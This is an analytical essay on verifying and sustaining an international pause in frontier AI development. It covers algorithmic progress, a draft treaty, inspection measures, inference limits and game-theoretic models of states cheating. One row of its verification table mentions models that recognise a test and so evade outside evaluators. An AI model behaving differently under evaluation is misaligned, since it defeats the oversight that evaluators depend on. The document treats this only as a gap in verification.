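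A commonly quoted rate of algorithmic progress, from a 2024 study of pretraining, is threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that such figures mislead. It lists three estimates of about three- to fourfold that seem to confirm one another. One of them, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is based on the price of running a model, which fell five- to tenfold a year for the same test scores, with better algorithms contributing about threefold. The cost of training matters more for a pause and need not fall at the same rate.

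Newer estimates for training are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) examined models that matched earlier ones with less compute. The median reduction was about tenfold a year, but individual cases ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the researchers considered the method quite unreliable. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calculated a reduction of about 60-fold a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. At that rate, the required compute would halve every two months, but Scher's overall guess was 20-fold a year. Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) and estimated about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and 50-fold.

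These figures mostly measure how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. One way to match it is distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute. A developer cheating on a pause would want to surpass the approved models, which distillation alone doesn't achieve. The rate relevant to cheating is therefore probably lower, though none of these studies measures by how much.

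### Would progress slow without large experiments?

All these rates come from a period when the compute used for the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. A pause would end that growth, so k would fall if algorithmic progress depends on it.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers the most direct evidence that better algorithms save more as compute grows. The researchers trained older and newer types of model at small scales and compared how much compute each needed for the same result. Replacing the LSTM, an older design for language models, with a modern transformer, the design behind today's models, saved about sixfold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the saving exceeds 20,000-fold, and most of it comes from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Much of the apparent stream of inventions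 may therefore be a few inventions that saved more compute as training runs grew. However, the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, and the experiments left out post-training.

Ho thinks better data also explains much of the progress, partly because models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Gains from data might continue during a pause, because the approved models could generate training text in bulk.

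*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that restricting chips slows AI meaningfully if new algorithms need ever more compute, and much less if they don't. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives examples of both. The transformer reduces training compute 10- to 50-fold at large scale, but such advances help little at small scale. By contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model under American export controls, and the final run took only 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 2,000 chips for two months.

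Inventing an algorithm can take far less compute than using it. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an analysis which found that about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. But people in the industry report that many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones, so a researcher without a large cluster would not know which ideas to trust.

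Economists have studied whether more researchers, human or artificial, could make up for missing compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), researchers easily replace compute in the baseline model, which treats research compute as one total, but hardly replace it at all in an alternative model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for experiments and compute for training as separate possible bottlenecks, so a shortage of either could stall progress.

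*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates whether AI could keep accelerating its own development with no additional chips or human researchers. This would require AI to take over research tasks quickly enough and each chip to do more and more research. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. The pace of efficiency gains was the largest source of uncertainty. Acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

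The 49% is not the chance that a pause would fail, because Tadepalli holds the compute for running AI researchers fixed and ignores shortages of compute for training and experiments. A hardwired pause would create those shortages while letting the compute for running models grow. Progress would probably slow under these conditions, but we can only guess whether it would slow to 40% a year.

### A draft treaty that limits research as well as training

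The most detailed attempt to deal with this problem is a draft treaty from November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict both the size of training runs and research into better algorithms. The draft sets these limits:

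- Training runs above 10^24 FLOP are banned.
- Further training of models that predate the agreement is banned above 10^23 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Runs below 10^22 FLOP are free.

The upper limit is lower than the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used for V3. Scher and colleagues set it that low partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the limit. Many of these are freely available, so the draft includes measures to limit how much people can improve them.

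For a run that needs approval, the developer must hand over the code, give inspectors supervised access to the data, and estimate the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run before it starts, and it may use only techniques on an approved list. A technical body can propose lower limits, and its director can impose them immediately for 30 days in an emergency.

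Within 120 days, states would also have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Running at 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP but less than three weeks to reach 10^22. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year (k = 3), a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take only 10^22 in a little over four years. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in less than three weeks without asking permission.

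The technical body could keep lowering the limits, but each reduction would bring smaller clusters under inspection. Scher and colleagues expect that home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. They also worry about sudden jumps in algorithmic progress, since the transformer alone brought roughly two years' worth, and about new approaches to AI that need little compute.

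The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, help spread training across unmonitored sites, or improve AI chips and how they are made. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal. Officials would monitor some of the restricted research and ban the rest, including funding, teaching or publishing it.

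### Which signs of forbidden research could inspectors check?

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a workshop paper by Scher from June 2026, lists 28 measures states could use to verify such a ban, but leaves open which research should be illegal. The table groups the most important measures by what inspectors would look for.

| Sign | How inspectors could look for it | What they could miss |
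|---|---|---|
| A new method in a declared training run | Automated review of the training code | Runs on undeclared chips |
| Banned experiments on declared chips | Software that classifies power use, memory traffic and users | Experiments that resemble permitted work |
| AI models doing banned research | Software that classifies prompts and answers | Disguised requests; models on undeclared chips |
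| Improved training data | Logging and reviewing the data | Improvements that are hard to define or to prove |
| A model that is better than its declared training can explain | Tests by outside evaluators | Secret models; models that recognise a test |
| A secret project | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work | Small teams with few outside contacts |
| Experiments on a few undeclared chips | No reliable method | Probably most of them |

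The last row shows the most serious gap, because Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of eight H100s. If a cheat discovered a better algorithm on such a cluster and then used it in a declared data centre, reviewers could notice the unfamiliar method in the code. Scher considers this check especially valuable because it would cover the largest data centres. It would not help against a cheat with a large enough hidden cluster, and a better algorithm reduces the size needed.

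Inspectors could also monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and they quote an Amazon research head who would trust fewer than 150 people with the compute for a frontier model. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would have a reasonable chance of noticing if several of them disappeared into a secret project. This chance shrinks as AI takes over the research, because a secret project would then need only chips and a capable model, with no human researchers who might defect.

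Much of a research ban's effect would come from the law itself. Scher guesses that once the research was illegal, the effort going into it would fall to 1% to 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, ten years at a tenth of the effort would bring as much progress as one year does now. If algorithms now become three times as efficient each year, a violation that takes 300,000 chips today would still take 100,000 after a ten-year pause, compared with five chips if progress had not slowed. Progress would probably slow by less than that, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and AI could replace some of the people who stopped. Still, even a ban that many people broke could keep chip controls effective for years longer.

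### How governments could lose the option

States might not agree on any of this until AI is more dangerous, and by then it could be too late. *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper by Peter Barnett of MIRI, lists 15 developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI. They fall into four groups: losing track of hardware, erosion of training limits, the creation of dangerous models, and loss of political support. Barnett judges four reversible, six difficult to reverse, and five almost impossible to reverse.

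One of the five is continued algorithmic progress, because a method can't be withdrawn once it is published. Another is creating a model that could cause a catastrophe or substantially help to develop another model that could. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Its developer could not prove to a rival state that every copy was gone, because training leaves copies on many machines. States would then have to monitor inference everywhere, down to very small clusters.

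The draft treaty mostly avoids this task. When Scher and colleagues wrote it in 2025, they thought existing models were probably not capable enough to speed up the development of superintelligence much. By October 2026, Tadepalli had cited reports from AI companies that their models were speeding up research. If those models already count as dangerous by Barnett's definition, an agreement that limits only training would come too late.

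Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and recommends acting early for that reason. *The Closing Window* calls on governments to track chips, keep the supply chain concentrated, develop monitoring hardware, follow AI capabilities and begin diplomacy. These steps are much less burdensome than a pause, and governments could take them before deciding whether they want one. But none of them would slow algorithmic progress, and Barnett thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research.

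### Gaining capability by running a model for longer

A model can perform better without further training by reasoning for longer, producing many answers and choosing the best, or working through a program that gives it tools and a memory. Epoch AI estimated that early reasoning models brought an improvement on some science and mathematics tests equivalent to using about ten times more training compute.

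In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that such methods leave a large gap in existing rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, but it sets no limit on inference. A capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that uses much more compute for each answer. The example is hypothetical, but 10^24 is the upper limit in the draft treaty. If the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a hundredfold saving would use up more than four years of the treaty's margin.

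Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, such as tracking what customers do and checking which model is running. Fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. They could work well where the company running the model cooperates and the adversary is an ordinary customer. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, which is the case that matters most between the United States and China. Further training can also remove safeguards built into a model. The ratings are mainly one person's judgement, although a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

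Capability gained this way requires chips every time it is used, which helps inspectors. Barnett points out that if dangerous uses need a lot of inference, they may be possible only in large data centres that are already monitored. A hidden cluster could still run for months on a single problem, such as finding a better training algorithm.

### Is policing research too intrusive and too leaky?

Few people would welcome foreign inspectors interviewing scientists, software monitoring their work computers, and officials reading their papers before publication. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. In the United States, a ban on publishing might also be unconstitutional. American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled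 on whether this violates the right to free speech. The government dropped a 1979 case that might have settled the question.

Scher and colleagues reply that states already restrict nuclear research, and that international control and narrow rules would limit abuse. They also argue that having no agreement would be worse, because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That argument will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence soon, and it doesn't help a scientist whose government uses the rules against its critics. The rules may not be narrow either, since the treaty's drafters concede that the restrictions might have to be fairly broad within AI.

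Better design could make the system less intrusive. Automated reviewers could read code inside the company and pass on only suspected violations. Officials could also monitor mainly AI systems that do research, which raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching people. Both ideas depend on software that a determined researcher or a capable model can't fool, and Scher lists building such software as an unsolved problem.

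Leaks are a weaker objection, because the restrictions only have to slow progress. A few secret discoveries would do limited damage if nobody could test them at scale or use them in a declared data centre. But a single discovery as important as the transformer could do much more damage, and it might come from a small group that no inspector was watching.

A longer pause needs more policing. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the violation that takes 300,000 chips today would still take about 11,000 after three years, so governments could probably sustain a three-year pause by controlling chips alone. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, controlling chips alone would work for about 18 months. For a ten-year pause, governments would have to restrict research or gamble that algorithms improve by less than 40% a year once the large training runs stop.

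## Whether rival states would keep to a pause

Even if governments could stop training at home by controlling chips or restricting research, they would have to keep choosing to do so. A country could take the lead by secretly resuming development, and a rival that kept to the pause could fall behind. When Anthropic called for a pause mechanism in June 2026, it wrote that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). Anthropic's own record illustrates the problem. In 2023 it promised to halt work that might be dangerous, but earlier in 2026 it loosened the promise, saying that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

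### The temptation to cheat

Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economics paper on pauses between rival powers, gives each outcome a value for the country making the choice:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

A country does better by advancing whether its rival pauses (3.2 instead of 2.5) or advances (1.0 instead of 0.6). If both countries reason this way, each gets 1.0, although each would have gotten 2.5 if both had paused.

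These values follow from Gan's assumptions about what governments want. Each country values survival at 1 and control over the most powerful AI at 4, and the two share control equally unless one succeeds in advancing alone. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's total value, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each has a 90% chance of a value of 3 (1 for survival plus 2 for half of the control), so its expected value is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.

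The Berkeley-led group makes the more favourable assumption, which Holliday described to Nautilus, that both states want a verified pause. Such states need reassurance but don't want to cheat an honest partner. Governments would be in this position if the chance of catastrophe from one country advancing alone were above 34%, rather than the 20% Gan uses, and Gan's other numbers were unchanged. Cheating would then be worth less than 2.5 even if nobody found out. Whether verification has to deter governments or only reassure them therefore depends on how dangerous they believe the next models would be.

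In Mint, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday address the temptation to cheat by treating the United States and China as players in a repeated game. A country that cheats gains at first, but once the other side finds out and resumes development, both lose the benefits of cooperation, and these losses may outweigh the gain. Suppose the values in the table were monthly payoffs. A country that cheated for a month would gain 0.7, then lose 1.5 in every later month because of the race that followed. A government would comply if it valued each month at least 32% as much as the month before. If the other side took a year to notice, the cheating country would gain 0.7 in each of those twelve months, and its government would comply only if it valued each month at least 91% as much as the month before. That still requires little patience, because a government at that threshold would value next year only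 about a third as much as this one.

But this argument works only if the game continues. The forum post *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that it would not continue indefinitely, so fear of losing future cooperation couldn't keep states honest. If a state gained a permanent advantage from a year of secret development, its rival would have no later round in which to punish it. A government's patience would then matter less than whether its rival could respond in time.

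### Plan A

Gan presents the paper as a test for agreements such as Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as the scenario *AI 2040*. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race. Without their intervention, companies would have created superintelligence in 2030. The governments pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. Research is open to both sides.

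According to the summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan also includes kill switches in each country's data centres. If the deal broke down, each government could use them to destroy the computing capacity its rival had added since the deal. The United States might also build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where destroying them would be less likely to start a world war.

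The same summary estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare. It estimates that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that verification would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. It also argues that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects. That argument applies to the years of slow development but not to the pause itself, because the open projects would stop advancing between 2035 and 2040, and a secret project would only have to pass the level they had reached.

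Gan's game models two self-interested governments choosing whether to comply. It therefore doesn't depend on world leaders suddenly putting aside politics, personal interest and greed, which is the fairy tale Semafor compares the plan to.

### The response window

A government that discovers cheating needs enough time to respond. American officials made this point about nuclear weapons in 1989, when they assessed how to verify the START treaty. They distinguished between collecting information, judging how much a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

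Gan calculates the time available to a leading country that is pausing while a follower secretly advances. Both countries keep building data centres during the pause, so their compute grows exponentially:

K(t) = K₀e^(gt)

Here K₀ is the compute at the start, t is the number of months and g is the growth rate, which Gan sets so that compute doubles every six months. After two years each country has 16 times as much compute. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a country that resumed research then would start at four times the speed of one that resumed on the first day.

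The follower makes progress in two ways:

monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The follower advances through its own research, which speeds up as its compute grows and its models improve, and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Gan sets the diffusion rate, δ, at 10.6%, so diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month.

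Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first. As the gap narrows, the follower has less to copy and has to rely on its own slower research. A follower that starts six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

A follower that begins cheating later in the pause faces the same gap but has more compute, so it catches up sooner. It needs 8.61 months if it starts after one year and 5.74 months if it starts after two. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a violation would be quick enough if the cheating began at the start of the pause, but too slow if it began a year later. The leader's response window is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart development. In Gan's main example the leader can restart at once, so the window equals the catch-up time.

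Gan therefore says that even if neither country has broken the agreement or gained on the other, each month leaves the leader less time to respond if the follower does cheat.

### How much monitoring deters a cheat

Gan then works out how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive. If inspectors would make an average of m discoveries a month while a country cheated, their chance of catching it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If they catch it in time, the other country restarts and both end up in a race worth 1.0. Otherwise the cheating country gets 3.2. Honest cooperation is worth 2.5, so a detection chance of about 32% is enough to remove the incentive to cheat.

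With a 12-month window, this takes 0.0319 discoveries a month, or one every 31 months on average. A shorter window needs more intensive monitoring, and both countries have to pay for it. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. Both conditions have to hold:

ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w ≤ (C − R) / η

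T, C and R are the values of successful cheating (3.2), cooperation (2.5) and a race (1.0), and η is the cost per unit of monitoring (27). The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating, and the right side is the most that the countries will pay for. The two sides are equal when the window is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Cost to each country | Worth paying? |
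|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | No |

The window reaches its critical length in month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but monitoring would cost each country more than it gained from the agreement.

The requirement of 32% is low because Gan asks only whether a country would gain on average by cheating. A government willing to gamble would still have a 68% chance of getting away with it. Many leaders would want better protection, but by Gan's formulas, even at the start of the pause, the most monitoring that either country would pay for has only a 49% chance of catching a cheat in time. A 90% chance would take six times as much monitoring as a 32% chance and cost each country about 5.2, more than three times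 what it gains by cooperating.

### Ways to make cooperation last longer

Cheaper monitoring would help most. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last at least until month 31.8, when Gan's game ends. The example is a 36-month pause, and the game ends early because a follower that started cheating any later could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never cooperate.

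Rival states could also agree to do safety research during the pause and let inspectors verify it. In Gan's example, the follower normally learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If the agreement required it to match the leader, the chance of catastrophe under cooperation would fall from 10% to 6.8%. The value of cooperation would rise from 2.5 to 2.6, making cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. Cooperation would then last until month 25.5. Governments already have a reason to want safety research during a pause, and in this model it also helps them keep the agreement.

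Delays in responding would instead shorten cooperation. If the leader needed one month to restart its development, cooperation would last until month 14.8, and if it needed two, until month 10.9. A country that had sent its researchers home or dismantled its training clusters would need even longer to restart, so a stricter pause could leave it less able to respond.

Plan A's pause would last 60 months. If compute kept doubling every six months, Gan's equations imply that the response window would shrink to little more than a month near the end. For cooperation to last that long, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes. This may be achievable, since Gan did not derive the cost from any real monitoring system. In Gan's example, monitoring takes up more than half of the gain from cooperation even at the start. If monitoring adds no more than 1% to the cost of a data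 centre, as Plan A's supporters estimate, it would probably be a much smaller burden.

But Gan counts only the money spent on monitoring. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who learns where the data centres are and how they work also learns how to attack or copy them, and cheaper sensors reduce this risk only if they reveal less.

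### How far to trust the dates

Gan repeatedly calls the inputs illustrative, and the dates are not forecasts. Several inputs, including the follower's lag of four to eight months and its catch-up time of about 12 months, come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* and are judgements rather than measurements. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control.

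ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) offers some outside support for Gan's assumption that a follower advances more slowly with nobody to follow. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely. Chinese developers learn from American models' answers, published techniques and leaked ideas, and they would lose much of this if American developers stopped. The estimate doesn't measure how long China would need to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

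The lag matters because similar rivals have less time to respond to each other. A follower six months behind, with the same compute as the leader and no diffusion, would catch up in 4.4 months, and cooperation could not begin unless monitoring were cheaper. Between countries with equal capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead, so an agreement works only if a small lead isn't decisive. Cooperation could last until month 12.4 if the cheating country needed 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead, but it could not begin if that country needed only six.

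Plan A would probably face these harder conditions. Its open research would help the trailing country catch up before the pause, and the pause would come much later than in Gan's example. Gan's capability scale runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The example pauses the leader at the start of this scale, while Plan A would pause near the end, where Gan assumes that the same compute yields ten times as much progress. At full speed, the first half of the scale takes 15 months and the second half only three, which illustrates the argument in *AI breakout time* that a later pause leaves a shorter window.

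In Gan's game, a country that discovers cheating can only restart its own development, but Plan A would also let it shut down or destroy its rival's newer data centres. If a cheat who was caught received a payoff of zero instead of the 1.0 from a race, a 22% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating. However, a kill switch would work only on declared data centres, and a careful cheat would use hidden ones.

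Gan also assumes that the leader loses its strategic position if it is overtaken, even temporarily. In the example, a follower that cheats throughout the 36-month pause passes the leader, but the leader has more research capacity and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6, after restarting. Cheating is therefore worthwhile for the follower only if it can use its temporary lead, perhaps for a military or cyber advantage. If all that matters is reaching the top first, the follower has much less reason to cheat, and a secret advance by the leader is the bigger worry.

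For the agreement to hold, governments would have to consider a race bad enough to avoid but not so bad that they would never start one. In Gan's simulation of the full scenario, a race between both countries has an 80% chance of catastrophe, twice the figure in the game. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by joining a race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. After six months of safety research, a race is survivable enough for the threat to work, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If AI is much less dangerous than the scenario assumes, cooperation is worth so little that it ends almost immediately.

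Even the benefit of a joint pause depends on what happens afterwards. In the same simulation, a two-year pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish developing its AI can also remove the danger from the other's. If it can't, and the other country continues its own development, the pause reduces the chance only from 99% to 79%. An agreement with no plan for the years after the pause would lose most of the benefit that was meant to justify monitoring.

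Gan solves the game separately for each date, and values cooperation as if it would last to the end of the pause. If both governments could foresee that the agreement would fail in month 19, complying in month 12 would be worth less to them, and they might stop complying sooner. Repeated renewals could make compliance more likely, because a government that broke the agreement would lose later opportunities to cooperate. Gan mentions renewals as a possible extension of the model but doesn't include them.

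### If the supply of training chips stopped growing

The length of the pause matters in Gan's analysis because Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during it. Gan doesn't work out the case of the hardwired pause, which would stop production of training-capable chips and eventually retire the old ones. The closest calculation in the paper halves the growth of the follower's research capacity, which lengthens the follower's catch-up time at the start from 12 months to 13.3.

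Setting the growth to zero in Gan's equations gives a catch-up time of about 15 months, however late the follower starts cheating. That window would remain well above 6.89 months, so with Gan's payoffs and a fixed 12-month window for responding to the leader, cooperation could last for the whole pause. This is an inference from the model, not one of Gan's results. It suggests that a rule against making new training chips would preserve each side's time to respond as well as limit the size of a violation.

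Retiring old chips would lengthen the window further. A follower left with a hundredth of its training chips would do its own research at a tenth of the speed and, by the same equations, take almost three years to catch up. It might take longer in practice, because Gan assumes that knowledge diffuses at the same rate however few chips the follower has, but a country needs chips to train a better model from copied knowledge.

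However, better algorithms would restart the clock. In the table, an improvement in algorithmic efficiency counts as an equal increase in training chips, while the actual number of chips and Gan's other inputs stay constant.

| Improvement in algorithms per year | Cooperation lasts for about |
|---|---|
| None | The whole pause |
| 1.5-fold | 6 years |
| 3-fold | 2 years |
| 10-fold | 10 months |

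Cooperation could last ten years only if algorithms improved by no more than about 30% a year. This limit is slightly stricter than the one of about 40% a year that would keep violations large enough for satellites to find. Retiring chips could make up for faster progress. If algorithms improved threefold a year and governments retired 99% of the training chips within two years, cooperation could last about six years instead of two.

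The old chips are unlikely to be retired that quickly if inference-only chips take four years to develop. As inference-only chips become more numerous, they could also help a cheat with reinforcement learning. How much the hardwired pause would slow a cheat therefore depends on how soon the old chips are retired and whether the new ones can contribute to training.

### A race that nobody can win outright

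Gan's clock matters because a secret advance can be decisive. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead study a game in which a lead is profitable but never decisive. The players are two companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

At every moment, each company chooses a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing). Safety, which includes alignment research and society's preparedness, improves at a constant speed g, slower than racing. There is no risk of disaster while neither company's capability exceeds the level of safety. When either company's does, both face a risk that stays the same or grows as the gap widens. A disaster would permanently end both companies' profits. Until then, a company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller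 rate β.

Fudenberg and Koh propose a pacing strategy with different rules for different positions:

- A company that is behind races until it catches up.
- A company that is ahead may race a little further, but then waits for its rival or for safety to catch up. If safety catches up first, the company advances only as fast as safety does.
- Two companies level with each other and with safety advance together at speed g. If they are moderately ahead of safety, they pause until it catches up.
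- If they are so far ahead of safety that waiting would cost too much, they race.

Whether companies would follow this strategy depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh measure this danger by an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as the changing risk does. They compare it with the profit growth a company gives up by slowing down. This loss is (1 − g)(α − β) for each company if both slow from racing to speed g, and (1 − g)α for a company that slows alone. A company loses more by slowing alone because its rival keeps growing at its expense.

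| Effective hazard | What the companies can sustain | Range if α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing | Above 1 |

In the middle range, both companies would be better off pacing together, but a company does best by racing if its rival is certain to race. They can sustain pacing with a grim trigger strategy, in which each paces as long as the other always has and races forever after any violation. This makes the repeated-game argument from Mint precise. The strategy works exactly when pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together.

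Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If g were 0.9 instead of 0.5 in the example, companies could sustain pacing once the hazard reached 0.1 instead of 0.5, because slowing down would sacrifice much less growth. This gives governments a reason to fund safety research beyond the one in Gan's model. Patience and greater danger also make pacing easier to sustain.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens if companies can hide their newest models, so that a company's progress becomes visible only after a delay L, when it releases the model. A company that secretly races can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds, and it keeps the lead if both then race. When the hazard is in the middle range, pacing therefore survives only if the delay is short enough. If the hazard is low, companies can't sustain pacing with any delay, and if it is high enough, they can sustain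 it however long the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay, which is also Amodei's first proposal for pacing.

The two papers disagree about whether restraint gets harder with time because they assume different things about a race:

| | Gan | Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint means | Stopping capability research | Advancing no faster than safety |
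| Effect of time | Growing compute makes a late violation faster | The maximum speed never changes |
| What a cheat can gain | A decisive lead | Higher profits, with no final victory |
| Monitoring | Costs money and may miss a violation | Costs nothing and always works, immediately or after a delay |
| Effect of greater danger | Can make the threat to restart empty | Makes pacing easier to sustain |

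Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions fit companies that expect to compete for many years. They fit two governments less well if either believes that the first to build superintelligence could permanently dominate the other. Such a government might accept a high risk of disaster for the chance of winning. Only a timely response would then deter it, so Gan's response window would matter more than the shared fear of catastrophe.

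The disagreement also affects what the United States might do before any agreement. In Gan's example, a leader can pause alone for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. ChinaTalk argues that America would lose less of its lead by slowing down than many people expect, so it could regulate its companies without a deal. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead. He would still pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

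Such a signal could matter because good monitoring does not guarantee cooperation. It is still an equilibrium for both countries to race even when Gan's conditions hold, and also in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's game. A government that expects its rival to cheat will race, even if inspectors could verify a pause cheaply.

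## Political will, economic cost and the conditions for ending a pause

The Berkeley-led group assumes that the United States and China both want to pause and need only proof that the other is pausing. In early December 2026 neither government wanted to pause, though both had agreed that autumn to talk to each other about the dangers of AI.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

President Trump rejected a slowdown as soon as Amodei and other company heads called for one in September. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. He has since acknowledged some risks but still opposes a slowdown. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports that on 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "bad elements"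 that needed careful management, and that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A day later he announced that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails". Nobody has explained what these would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

In the same briefing Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. That would rule out Plan A's suggestion that the United States build new data centres in Mongolia.

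The US administration has an AI accord with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments cover how the companies control their models and do not limit how much they train them.

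China's foreign ministry first answered the September calls by warning against fear-mongering, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). A day later, its spokesperson said that China gives development and security equal emphasis and wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, as Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports. China's tone has since warmed, and in Shenzhen Xi told Trump that their countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

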